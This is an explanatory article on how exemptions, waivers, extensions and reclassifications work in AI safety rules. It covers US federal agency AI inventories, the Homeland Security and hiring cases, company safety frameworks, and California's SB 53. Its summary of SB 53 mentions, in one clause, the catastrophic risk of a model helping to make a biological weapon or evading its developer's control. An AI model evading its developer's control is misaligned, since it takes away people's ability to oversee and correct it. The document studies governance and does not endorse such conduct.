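# Published exemptions and waivers in AI safety rules and company safety frameworks

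## What exceptions to safety rules are, and how publishing them might matter

An exception to a safety rule is any authorised way of not meeting a requirement that would otherwise apply. A regulator may excuse one company from one test, a legislature may exempt small firms from a law, and a company may rewrite its own safety rules. Rules for artificial intelligence contain all these kinds of exceptions, and often require whoever uses one to record or publish the reason.

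Exceptions are an ordinary part of law. In *Unrules* (2021), Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters searched US federal law by computer for words that impose duties and words that lift them, such as "waive" and "exempt". They found roughly one word that lifts a duty for every five or six that impose one. Some exceptions are carveouts, which lawmakers write into a rule for a whole category of people or products. Others are dispensations, which officials grant case by case once the rule exists.

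### Seven ways out of one test

Terms for exceptions vary between legal systems and even within one. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, distinguishes two terms in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017). It uses "waiver" when Congress has expressly allowed an agency to excuse someone from a rule, and "exemption" when the permission is only implied. For comparing safety rules, it is more useful to look at how much of the rule is lifted and who decides.

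Benchmate is a fictional AI model that helps laboratories plan chemical experiments. Under an equally fictional rule, before a developer releases a chemistry model, outside testers must spend thirty days checking whether it could help a novice make a poison, and the developer must publish the results. Benchmate could reach customers without that test, or before it, by any of these routes.

| Route | What it is | How it releases Benchmate |
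|---|---|---|
| Exemption | A decision or provision that takes a person, product or use outside a rule | The rule leaves out models sold only to licensed laboratories, and Benchmate is one of them. |
| Waiver | A decision to drop a named requirement in a particular case, while the rest of the rule still applies | The regulator lets the developer's own staff replace the outside testers. The thirty days and the published results remain. |
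| Extension | Permission to meet a requirement later than the deadline | The developer releases Benchmate in March and has until September to finish the test. |
| Comply or explain | A rule that people may meet either by following it or by stating publicly why they have not | The developer skips the test and posts a statement that it could find no qualified testers. |
| Reclassification | Moving a system into a category to which the requirement does not apply | The developer relabels Benchmate as a document search tool. |
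| Amendment | Changing the rule itself, so that nobody needs an exception | The regulator limits the rule to models above a certain size. Benchmate is smaller. |
| Escape clause | A provision in a company's safety framework that lets it lower its own requirements under stated conditions | The developer had promised the same test in its framework, unless a rival released a similar model untested. A rival does. |

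Comply or explain, which the UK's corporate governance code made familiar, differs from the other exceptions because a developer that explains why it did not comply has still met the rule. Reclassification is easy to confuse with exemption. In an exemption, the rule-maker decides that a rule should not apply to a class of systems, whereas reclassification moves a system into a different existing class, sometimes on the developer's authority alone. The move may be correct if the system was in the wrong class to begin with.

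The escape clause in the last row depends on a safety framework, a document in which an AI developer says how it will assess severe risks from its models and what safeguards it will apply. Its central promises have an if-then form. For example, if tests find that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, the developer will add protections before release or hold the model back. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of these practices remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements.

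A company with a safety framework both writes the rules and decides whether to allow exceptions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compared twelve frameworks. Eight contained conditions for halting a model's release, and seven contained conditions for halting its development. The only element METR found in all twelve was a provision for updating the framework. The argument for an escape clause that depends on rivals' actions is based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, including rivals' models. By this argument, if a competitor's untested chemistry model is already on sale, holding back Benchmate protects nobody.

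### Why rule-makers allow exceptions

A rule is a generalisation, and some cases will not fit it. There may be an emergency, a technology the drafters did not foresee, a firm for which compliance would cost far more than for others, or a conflict with another public good. Coglianese and colleagues give the example of a Google motion sensor that used radar above the normal power limit. The US communications regulator granted a waiver, partly because the sensor would let people with impaired movement or speech control a phone by gesture, and only after finding that it would hardly disturb other users of the spectrum. ACUS suggests that agencies consider taking applications from anyone who can show that different conduct would achieve the rule's purpose just as well. Benchmate's developer, for instance, might have a better test than the one in the rule. If agencies refuse every such request,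 firms will see rules applied absurdly and lose respect for them.

An applicant benefits from an exception immediately, but the harm may come decades later, to people who never heard of the application. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempted ships from certain water-pollution requirements because, as one of its officials later recalled, the matter did not seem important. Ships then emptied ballast water into the Great Lakes for decades, which brought in the zebra mussels that still clog drainage pipes there.

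### What publication might do

Lawmakers who ask for published reasons hope that publicity will limit exceptions. An official who must publish a reason first has to find one that will hold up to outside scrutiny, and some requests will fail at that point. Once the reason is published, engineers can check its facts, competitors can ask why they were treated differently, and journalists can ask who gained. In 2018 the EPA gave a "financial hardship waiver" from a renewable-fuel requirement to a refinery owned by Carl Icahn, a billionaire who had advised President Trump on regulation. An agency that must publish both the hardship claim and the owner's name has some motive to reconsider such a waiver.

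ACUS therefore advises agencies to publish a written explanation of each waiver or exemption where they can. The advice is sensible and comes from people who know administrative law, but they don't measure whether publishing reasons makes exceptions rarer. It can also only do so if someone checks the reasons and the official or company minds being caught out.

Another ACUS recommendation, that agencies treat similar applicants alike, leads in the opposite direction. When an agency also publishes its reasons for an exemption, the next applicant need only show that its case resembles the last one. Courts have long worked this way. Sherwin, writing in *The University of Chicago Law Review*, describes how judges who explain their decisions state reasons "from which future outcomes can and will be deduced". A regulator that waives outside testing for Benchmate because the developer's own laboratory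 is better equipped will struggle to refuse the next developer with a good laboratory.

Normalization happens when people come to treat repeated exceptions as ordinary practice. The best-known example scholars have studied is NASA's handling of known faults before it lost the space shuttle Challenger. US law lets the maker of a medical device avoid full review if the device is "substantially equivalent" to an approved one, so each clearance can support another. Coglianese and colleagues cite a 2011 finding that only 1% of devices reached the market through the full process. They also report that US officials had come to grant exemptions from blowout-preventer testing routinely before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, and had approved more only days before the explosion. Exceptions became routine in both the device and drilling cases, but neither case shows whether publishing the reasons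 for them would have sped this up or slowed it down.

AI companies may follow a rival's exception even when the rival gives no written reason for it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that companies can undercut rivals by spending less on safety, so when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. An escape clause tied to a rival's conduct writes that incentive into a company's safety framework.

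A long run of similar waivers may instead mean that the rule was wrong. ACUS recommends that agencies consider revising the rule in such cases. Revising a rule to include its exceptions can correct it or weaken it, and readers have to look at the reasons for the exceptions to tell which.

Both expectations assume that people will keep using the kind of exception that needs a justification, but they may not. If a waiver requires a signed public statement and reclassification requires only a changed entry in a spreadsheet, a developer with a release date to meet will be tempted to reclassify. The duty to justify waivers would then lead developers to depart from the rules in ways that need no justification. Firms do plan around where rules stop applying. When the US Clean Air Act exempted existing plants from some pollution limits, owners had a reason to keep old plants running longer instead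 of building cleaner ones.

New York City's law on hiring software illustrates how hard it can be for outsiders to see whether a rule applies. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers to obtain a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and to post the results. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, weights it above every other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The law can therefore cover one employer and not another with identical software, and it provides no formal way to challenge an employer's view of whether it is covered. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators examined 391 employers and found 18 posted audits and 13 notices to job applicants. The rest may have broken the law, decided that it did not cover them, or used no such tool, and outsiders cannot tell which. The New York State Comptroller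 has since audited the city's enforcement and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These employers could avoid an audit, not a duty to justify an exception, so the case is better evidence that companies can decide unseen that a rule does not cover them than that a duty to justify exceptions would motivate them to do so.

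Companies can amend their rules nearly as quietly, even where the law requires them to give a reason. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of company safety frameworks with the companies' own accounts of what they had changed. Eight revisions came with such an account. They contained 392 material changes, and for 252 of these (64%) a reader of the account alone would not have learned what had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if merely naming the type of commitment involved counts as identifying the change. Zhu also found that, across twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies left 70% of weakenings unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that accelerates research, in a revision whose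 announcement described capability levels as being "sharpened". The percentages are approximate because language models did much of the work of classifying changes and no second person checked it independently, though the pattern held when other models repeated a sample of the work.

California and the European Union already require companies to explain revisions to their frameworks. Zhu objects that a company can explain why it revised a document without listing what it changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that a company may tighten its internal practice while simplifying the public text, or do the reverse. Without a log of changes and reasons, an outsider has trouble telling whether a company has adapted its safety commitments or weakened them.

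### Rate of use, scrutiny and precedent

A count of waivers is not enough to tell whether exceptions are being used sparingly, becoming routine, or moving to less visible channels. Three measures together come closer to distinguishing these possibilities.

The rate of use is the number of exceptions divided by the number of systems the rule covers. Twenty waivers is a rate of about 67% if the rule covers thirty systems, but less than 1% if it covers three thousand. Either number may be unavailable. Few US agencies have to publish their dispensations in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and Coglianese and colleagues think a full count might be impossible. In New York City, the number of covered systems is missing, because outsiders don't know how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers.

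Scrutiny concerns who can read, question and reject the reasons for an exception. Thousands of people may read a statement on a company's website without any of them having the power to reject it. Coglianese and colleagues argue that exceptions get less scrutiny than new duties under US law, because a firm that bears a duty can sue, while the people an exception leaves unprotected may be unorganised and lack standing in court. When the US workplace safety agency tightened its limit on benzene, a carcinogen, it left out 800,000 service-station workers. Litigants fought over the new limit up to the Supreme Court, but none of them objected to the omission.

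The measure of precedent is whether anyone later cites an exception, formally or informally, as a reason for another one, or whether rule-makers write it into the rule. Identical wording in successive waivers suggests that an earlier waiver served as an informal precedent.

If publishing exceptions discourages people from granting them, all kinds of exceptions should become rarer. If it makes exceptions seem normal, they should become more common, and the reasons given for later ones should resemble those given earlier. If people are replacing waivers with other kinds of exceptions, waivers should fall while reclassifications or amendments rise.

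Suppose a testing rule covers 100 AI systems in each of two countries. In the first, the regulator grants and publishes 20 waivers of the test, and nobody reclassifies any systems. In the second, the regulator grants and publishes 2 waivers, and developers move 18 others into a category the rule does not cover. Twenty systems escape the test in each country, but the waiver rate is 20% in the first and 2% in the second, so the second would look ten times as strict to anyone comparing the public registers.

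The relabelling country's figures can mislead in another way. If its regulator divides by the systems that remain in the covered category, the result is 2/82, or about 2.4%, which leaves the 18 relabelled systems out of both the numerator and the denominator. The denominator has to be the number of systems that the rule covered before any were moved. Relabelling also removed the 18 from the whole rule, whereas a waiver would have excused them only from the test.

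Outsiders can scrutinise 20 sets of reasons in the waiving country but only 2 in the relabelling country. They also have a better chance of spotting a precedent in the waiving country. If it granted 15 of the 20 waivers for the same reason, any reader of the register could notice and ask whether the rule needed changing, whereas 15 identical reclassifications might leave no public trace. Some of the 18 reclassified systems may never have belonged in the covered category, in which case moving them was right and they should not count as exceptions. Outsiders cannot tell how many, because the reasons for the moves are not published.

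## Extensions, waivers and reclassified systems in US federal agencies

Most US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. When an agency excuses one of its riskier uses from the required safeguards, it must also publish the reason. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies, wrote these rules in 2024 and replaced them in 2025. The rules cover the government's own AI, unlike waivers such as Utah's, which go to private firms.

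Agencies have reported almost no waivers, although the rules have allowed them since the first version. Agencies took many extensions while OMB offered them. At the next deadline, when OMB no longer offered extensions, several agencies moved systems out of the category that requires safeguards.

### The waiver test

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024) set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. An agency had to assess such a system's impact, test it in realistic conditions, have someone outside the development team evaluate it, monitor it and train the staff who used it. If the system affected people's rights, the agency also had to check it for discrimination and notify people who received an adverse decision. An agency that could not meet these requirements by 1 December 2024 had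 to stop using the system unless it had an extension or a waiver.

The Trump administration replaced that memo in April 2025 with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21. The new memo merged the two classes into one, called high-impact AI. This class covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety. OMB kept most of the practices, including testing, impact assessments, independent review and appeals, but dropped the specific duties to mitigate discrimination and to notify people of adverse decisions. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to bring their systems into compliance or switch off any system that did not comply.

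Both memos use identical wording for the waiver test. Each agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more practices for a particular system after assessing the system's risks in its setting. The officer must conclude in writing either that meeting the requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or that it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A veterans' hospital might rely on the first ground if it would otherwise have to switch off a working patient alarm while waiting for an independent review. The second ground is looser because the 2025 memo defines neither "unacceptable" nor "critical".

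The officer cannot delegate the decision and does not need OMB's approval, but must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days with its scope, justification and supporting evidence. A waiver has no maximum term, but the officer must certify each year that it is still valid and may revoke it at any time. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, as far as law and government policy allow, or state publicly that it has no waivers. The officer is also responsible for promoting AI adoption in the agency.

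The 2025 waiver standard has the same wording as the one before it, which doesn't support Langevin's description of it as broader and more permissive in *Who Governs Government AI?* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). OMB did loosen the procedure for taking a system out of the risky class altogether in 2025.

### Ways to avoid the safeguards without a waiver

| Route | Who decides, and on what grounds | How long it lasts | Who learns of it |
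|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver (2024 and 2025) | The chief AI officer, if a practice would raise overall risk or impede critical operations | No fixed limit, with yearly certification | OMB within 30 days; the public, through a summary and justification |
| Extension (2024 only) | OMB, if the agency cannot feasibly comply in time | Up to one year, with no renewal | OMB, through the application; the public, through the inventory |
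| Finding that a presumed risky use is not one (2024) | The chief AI officer, on a documented risk assessment | No fixed limit, with yearly certification | OMB within 30 days; the public, through a summary and justification |
| Finding that a presumed high-impact use is not one (2025) | "An appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing | No fixed limit | OMB, if it asks; the public, through a summary and justification |
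| Pilot (2025) | The chief AI officer, if the trial is limited in scale and duration | No figure given | The public sees the label in the inventory, without a reason |
| Retirement | The agency, for any reason | Until the agency restarts the system | The public, through the inventory |

The third and fourth rows are forms of reclassification. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for decisions in any of fifteen areas, among them medical diagnosis, biometric identification by police, immigration risk assessments and federal hiring. An agency can rebut the presumption by finding that a particular system does not meet the definition. Under the 2024 memo only the chief AI officer could do so, and had to tell OMB within 30 days and certify the finding every year. Since 2025 a lower-ranking official has been able to do it by notifying the chief AI officer. (A checklist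 at the end of the 2025 memo still includes these findings among the things agencies report directly to OMB, but the section that sets out the duty requires it only on request.)

An agency that has not finished the independent review of a screening tool in 2026 could use a waiver or find that the tool is not high-impact. A waiver would excuse the agency from that one practice, but the chief AI officer would have to sign it personally, justify it to OMB within a month and renew it every year. The public could also see from the published summary that a high-impact system was running without a safeguard. A finding that the tool is not high-impact would exempt it from every required practice and need no renewal. Both routes require a published reason, but an agency would have reason to prefer reclassification because the other burdens are lighter and it would not have to admit that a safeguard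 was missing.

Agencies do not have to publish a reason for exempting a pilot. The exemption has a sensible purpose, because an agency can hardly learn how a tool performs in real conditions without trying it. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable and, when possible, let people opt out. In 2024, OMB excluded only narrower activities, such as evaluating a vendor's product before buying it or testing a system under controlled conditions.

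Retiring a system by switching it off is not really an exception, since the memo requires agencies to stop using systems that lack safeguards. Outsiders can check that a system was retired only if its entry stays in the inventory. In its *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), OMB therefore told agencies to keep the entries for retired uses and mark them as no longer in use. It also said agencies could not withhold a use from the public to avoid embarrassment.

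Some systems never enter this process. Neither memo covers AI that forms part of a national security system. The 2025 memo also exempts intelligence agencies from the minimum practices, and the Defense Department does not have to list its AI uses individually.

### Extensions in 2024

Agencies had reported 227 rights- or safety-impacting AI uses by 16 December 2024, and 206 of them (91%) had an extension of up to a year, according to the government's *2024 AI Use Case Inventory* (2024). FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* reported that the consolidated list covered 1,757 uses and that 145 of the 227 were at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

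Agencies most often wanted more time to carry out independent evaluations, mitigate emerging risks and complete impact assessments. Agencies use these practices to find out whether a system is safe enough to run, so an extension could leave a system running for a year before anyone outside its development team evaluates it.

Extensions did get outside scrutiny from OMB, which considered why the agency could not comply, how it was limiting the risk in the meantime, and whether refusing would interrupt critical services. It is hard to judge how demanding that review was, because the December figures include the extensions OMB granted but not the requests it refused.

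The 91% also depends on when the systems were counted, because later versions of the 2024 inventory contain more of them. Figures in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* imply a later 2024 total of about 2,100 uses, of which roughly 16%, or some 340, were rights- or safety-impacting. If the number of extensions stayed at 206, the rate would fall to about 60%. The number of extensions may also have risen, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 91%, or higher.

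OMB had said that it would not renew any extension, so the last ones would run out by December 2025. Then the 2025 memo rescinded the old one and set a new deadline of April 2026. Agencies that had missed the December 2024 deadline therefore had sixteen months to comply instead of twelve, and did not have to apply for the extra time. OMB may not have intended this, but the new deadline had the same effect as renewing the extensions.

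### The April 2026 deadline

By autumn 2025 nearly every agency with a published compliance plan had described a procedure for granting waivers. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* reviewed twenty of the plans and found none in which an agency reported approving a waiver. Four agencies said they had found no use that needed a waiver. Others, including the Department of Homeland Security, explained how they would grant a waiver but did not disclose whether they had granted any.

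When the deadline came, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done, and FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* again found almost no waivers. The one it described was at the Department of Energy, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had waived independent review and told OMB so. But it classed the tool as not high-impact, which would mean the tool needed neither the review nor the waiver. The entry, as FedScoop quoted it, gave no reason. The department may have chosen to apply the practices more widely than it had to, but this single waiver doesn't show how agencies use waivers for high-impact systems.

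The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reclassified systems instead. Energy relabelled its two high-impact uses in operation, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as not high-impact. The EPA did the same with a records management system. None of the three sounds like a system that decides anyone's rights, so the original labels may well have been mistakes. But the agencies changed them in the same month that the high-impact label began to carry obligations.

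Veterans Affairs, which has more high-impact uses than any other agency, filled in all nine compliance fields for the 90 it has in operation, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them, which exempted them from the requirements. If those four are really out of use, the agency did what the memo requires. FedScoop took most of this information from entries the agencies wrote themselves, which did not always match what their press offices said. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as not yet done.

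The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had posted no update. Homeland Security had been operating at reduced capacity for more than fifty days because of a partial government shutdown. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, did not accept the shutdown as an excuse, since agencies had known the date for a year.

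So far this is modest evidence that agencies were moving from waivers to other ways of avoiding the requirements. There were few reclassifications, and the agency with the most at stake largely completed the required paperwork. The waiver test may itself have kept the number of waivers low, because an agency that is merely behind with its paperwork would struggle to argue that finishing it would impede critical operations. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, expected waivers to become more common as agencies refined their approach.

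In the consolidated government-wide inventory for 2025, about 430 of some 3,600 uses (12%) were high-impact. A year earlier, roughly 340 uses (16%) were in the risky classes. The number rose, but the share fell because agencies reported many more low-risk uses. NASA alone went from 18 entries to 425 when it began to include research projects. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be between 13% and 14%, and the change of definition may account for some of the remaining drop.

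Agencies also listed 110 uses in a new category, "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". Homeland Security listed more than 40% of them.

### Homeland Security's "principal basis" findings

Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory classed 51 active AI uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. The article found many of the 46 at Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Of the 97 uses that might have needed safeguards (the 51 and the 46), the department itself determined that 47% were not high-impact. The same calculation for the rest of the government gives roughly 14%.

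One of the 46 is a Palantir product called ELITE, short for Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement. It serves the ICE officers who arrest and deport people, using generative AI to extract information from records such as rap sheets and warrants. The department reasoned that ELITE only produces address data in a standard format, and that this output is not a principal basis for any decision with significant effects on individuals. The department gave similar reasons for most of the 46, saying that each tool supports a decision that someone makes on other grounds.

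This argument has a basis in the rule. OMB says in a footnote to the 2025 memo that AI can be part of the process in a high-impact area without its output being a principal basis for the decision. Some distinction of this kind is necessary, because otherwise an agency would have to run an impact assessment and an appeals process for every search tool an immigration officer uses. If officers take an address from ELITE, check it against the warrant and decide based on the warrant, the department's description is fair.

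Critics answer that a tool can shape a decision without being the official reason for it. ICE uses ELITE to map "potential deportation targets" in an area, according to 404 Media reporting cited in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026). A wrong address, or a map that makes one neighbourhood look more promising than another, could send armed officers to a family's door even if a human then decides whom to arrest. Froude, an analyst at the legal group Democracy Forward, calls DHS's reliance on human review a fallacy. OMB's memo gives her some support, because it allows a tool to be classified as high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight".

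Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, thinks the problem is the "principal basis" test itself. High-stakes AI usually informs a person who then makes the decision, so it can be very hard to tell whether the AI's output was a "principal" basis for it. She would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is much easier to establish. Her test would cover far more systems, including harmless ones.

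The two sides disagree about how officers use ELITE's output, which could be measured. The department would have a strong case for calling the tool "support" if officers often corrected or ignored its addresses, but a weak one if they nearly always went to the addresses it gave. The department's published reason for ELITE describes the output but not what officers do with it, so readers cannot tell which account is right.

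The department did class its best-known tool, Mobile Fortify, as high-impact. CBP and ICE agents use this phone app to compare a person's face or fingerprints with agency records. Agents had been using it since May 2025, but by January 2026 ICE had not completed an impact assessment, developed monitoring for harm to privacy and civil liberties, or set up an appeal process for people the app misidentifies. The rules allowed this until the April deadline, by which the department had to finish the safeguards, get a waiver or stop using the app. It published no update until July, so for three months outsiders could not tell which it had done.

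### The July 2026 revisions

The Department of Homeland Security's updated AI inventory came more than three months late, but in most cases it contained what OMB had asked for. The department had generally filled in the safeguard fields for its more than fifty high-impact uses. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compared the new version with January's and found several uses that were no longer classified as high-impact or no longer listed as in operation.

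CBP downgraded a tool called Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no justification and erased the safeguard entries it had filled in. Tom Bowman of CDT called this perhaps the most troubling entry, because CBP had done the work and then "deleted the evidence of it". The downgrade also falls short of OMB's rule, which requires agencies to publish a justification for each such finding.

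The department did give a reason for another downgrade. Its officers use the Consular Consolidated Database, with facial recognition, to look for fraud in visa applications. The department described this as an advanced search function whose outputs are not a principal basis for any decision. Outsiders can at least challenge that reason, for example by asking what happens to an applicant whose face the system matches to the wrong record.

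ICE moved its License Plate Capture and Analysis tool, which had been in operation since September 2025, back to a pilot. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes tracking private vehicles over time in public places. A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices only if it is limited in scale and duration, and ICE did not explain how a tool it had run for most of a year met those limits. It also removed the tool's safeguard entries, which had all read "in-progress". Drivers have no obvious way to opt out of a licence-plate reader, though OMB's memo requires that choice only "when possible".

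The department took on more obligations for Answer Engine, a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), by moving it up into the high-impact class. It also published information about the tool's safeguards. Bowman took this as a sign that reclassification can work. But the department declared an appeal process "not applicable" to the tool, although he thought an error could lead to someone being detained or prevented from travelling. ICE also disclosed that an AI translation service for immigration interviews, which it had listed as not yet deployed, had been running since June 2025. The new entry was detailed, but the public learned of the tool about a year late.

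The department retired four uses. Two were high-impact ICE tools, one that screened job applicants' CVs and one called Hurricane Score, which ICE had used since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely a person was to abscond while an immigration case was pending. These two may be the clearest cases of the deadline working as OMB intended, if the department dropped them because they could not meet the safeguards. The department also deleted, without explanation, the entry for AskTSA, an assistant that sorts passengers' questions. OMB's 2024 instructions had forbidden agencies to delete retired uses because a reader of the new list alone would not know that the tool had existed.

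The downgrades and the move back to a pilot involve only a handful of systems, so we can infer little from them about how often the department reclassifies systems. When CBP and ICE decided that the safeguards no longer applied, they also removed the safeguard details they had published. Anyone who had not saved the January version could not see what had changed.

### A power to waive prohibited uses

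A revised Homeland Security directive on AI took effect in September 2026. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that the directive allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any requirement, including its bans on uses such as improper large-scale monitoring or tracking of individuals. The department first set out a list of prohibited uses in January 2025, as FedScoop reported in *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*.

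A waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, expects that any competent chief AI officer could write a justification that meets this condition. Bowman objects that the officer can lift a ban indefinitely, without review by the privacy or civil rights offices and without telling Congress or the public.

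OMB's waiver requirements fill only part of that gap. OMB requires a 30-day report, yearly certification and a published summary for waivers of its own minimum practices. The bans are the department's own rules, so waiving one may not trigger any of these requirements. The department could have to publish a waiver for a late impact assessment but not a waiver of its ban on mass surveillance.

Wilkinson describes the power but no use of it. Her article mentions a case that could test it. In September, ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that would enable it to monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal behaviour in advance. ICE said it would assess any AI in the contract for consistency with the directive.

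### The same argument in federal hiring

Most of Homeland Security's 46 findings use the words "principal basis", and other agencies have given the same reason for theirs. This is weak evidence that one finding set a precedent for the next, because the words come from OMB's definition and anyone applying it will repeat them. An August 2026 memo from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, is better evidence.

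OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for decisions on federal employment, including pre-employment screening. But OPM told agencies that several common uses generally fall outside this category. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, lists them as writing job announcements, evaluating applicants, reviewing files before an offer and analysing hiring data. OPM reasons that the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the result, because the official's own review then justifies the decision. OPM added that having a human involved does not by itself exempt a system.

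OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* also gives agencies model wording for finding that a system is not high-impact, and a sample waiver justification. A personnel office that wants to use AI to assess candidates can adapt that wording instead of working out its own reasons. OMB had encouraged something similar when it told agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks.

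The argument for a shared template is good. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, according to OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, and OPM had found agencies "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. If agencies were treating a tool that drafts job advertisements as high-impact, they were putting effort into safeguards that protected nobody. A shared template also makes agencies more consistent and lets critics examine the reasoning once instead of searching for it in dozens of inventories.

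Anex-Ries welcomed the clarity but thought OPM had gone too far on tools that evaluate applicants. Under its guidance, an AI tool could assess a candidate, summarise the application and recommend a decision, and the agency might still not have to test the tool or monitor it for adverse effects. His objection is strongest where officials have many applications and little time, because they are then most likely to rush the independent review that OPM's argument depends on. OPM reminded agencies that they may use a system even if it is labelled high-impact.

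Template wording also makes published reasons less informative to the public. OMB's waiver test requires an assessment of the particular system in its setting, and in 2024 OMB required the same for a finding that a system was not high-impact. An agency that copies OPM's paragraph will have published a justification, but readers will not learn from it whether its officials actually review the data and evaluate the logic.

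### Who checks the classifications

In February 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, found that Homeland Security did not verify whether the entries in its AI inventory were correctly described as AI. One of the two cybersecurity uses listed was not AI. A year later the department's inspector general found that it had initially left 66 uses out of its reporting, including ICE's facial recognition system, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI*. The department needs no waiver or reclassification for a system it leaves out, and no rate of exceptions will include that system.

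The January 2026 inventory fared better. GAO concluded in February that it contained the required information, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports, though the entries revealed little about how well the enforcement tools performed. By October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, judged that the department and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. These verdicts need not conflict, because GAO was checking whether the department had supplied the required information, and an entry can be complete while showing that the safeguards are unfinished. GAO also completed its review before the July deletions.

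An audit of this kind tests whether an agency has reported its classification, which is easier than testing whether the classification is right. Inspectors general have started to test the latter. The Small Business Administration, which supports lending to small firms, had identified no high-impact uses by April 2026. In September, its inspector general said that it needed better classifications for such uses (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*).

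Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings, who analysed the consolidated inventory for 2025, considers "principal basis" an extremely narrow definition and found that agencies often relied on it. She also found that some agencies do not maintain the identification numbers that OMB requires for each use. Without these numbers, outside researchers comparing inventories may mistake a tool that was renamed and reclassified in the same year for two tools, one that disappeared and one that never needed safeguards.

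## California and New York: binding companies to rules they can rewrite

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. No official can waive any part of a framework. A developer that wants an exception has to rewrite its framework and publish a reason, or interpret the existing text so that it doesn't need one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, works much the same way.

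### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon or evade its developer's control.

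A framework must cover ten topics, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what protections it adds and how it uses outside assessors. The company must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the law sets no minimum standard for the approach. For example, it does not specify how many outside assessors to use or when to use them.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material" or list acceptable grounds for a change, and nobody outside the company has to approve one. The company also does not have to list what it changed, and Zhu found that many companies' accounts of their revisions omit this information. The wording also seems to let a company weaken a rule, release a model under the weaker version and publish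 its reason up to a month later. The company would still have to publish a report with the model, summarising its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow the framework.

Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A redaction therefore works much like comply or explain, except that readers cannot check the company's description against the missing text.

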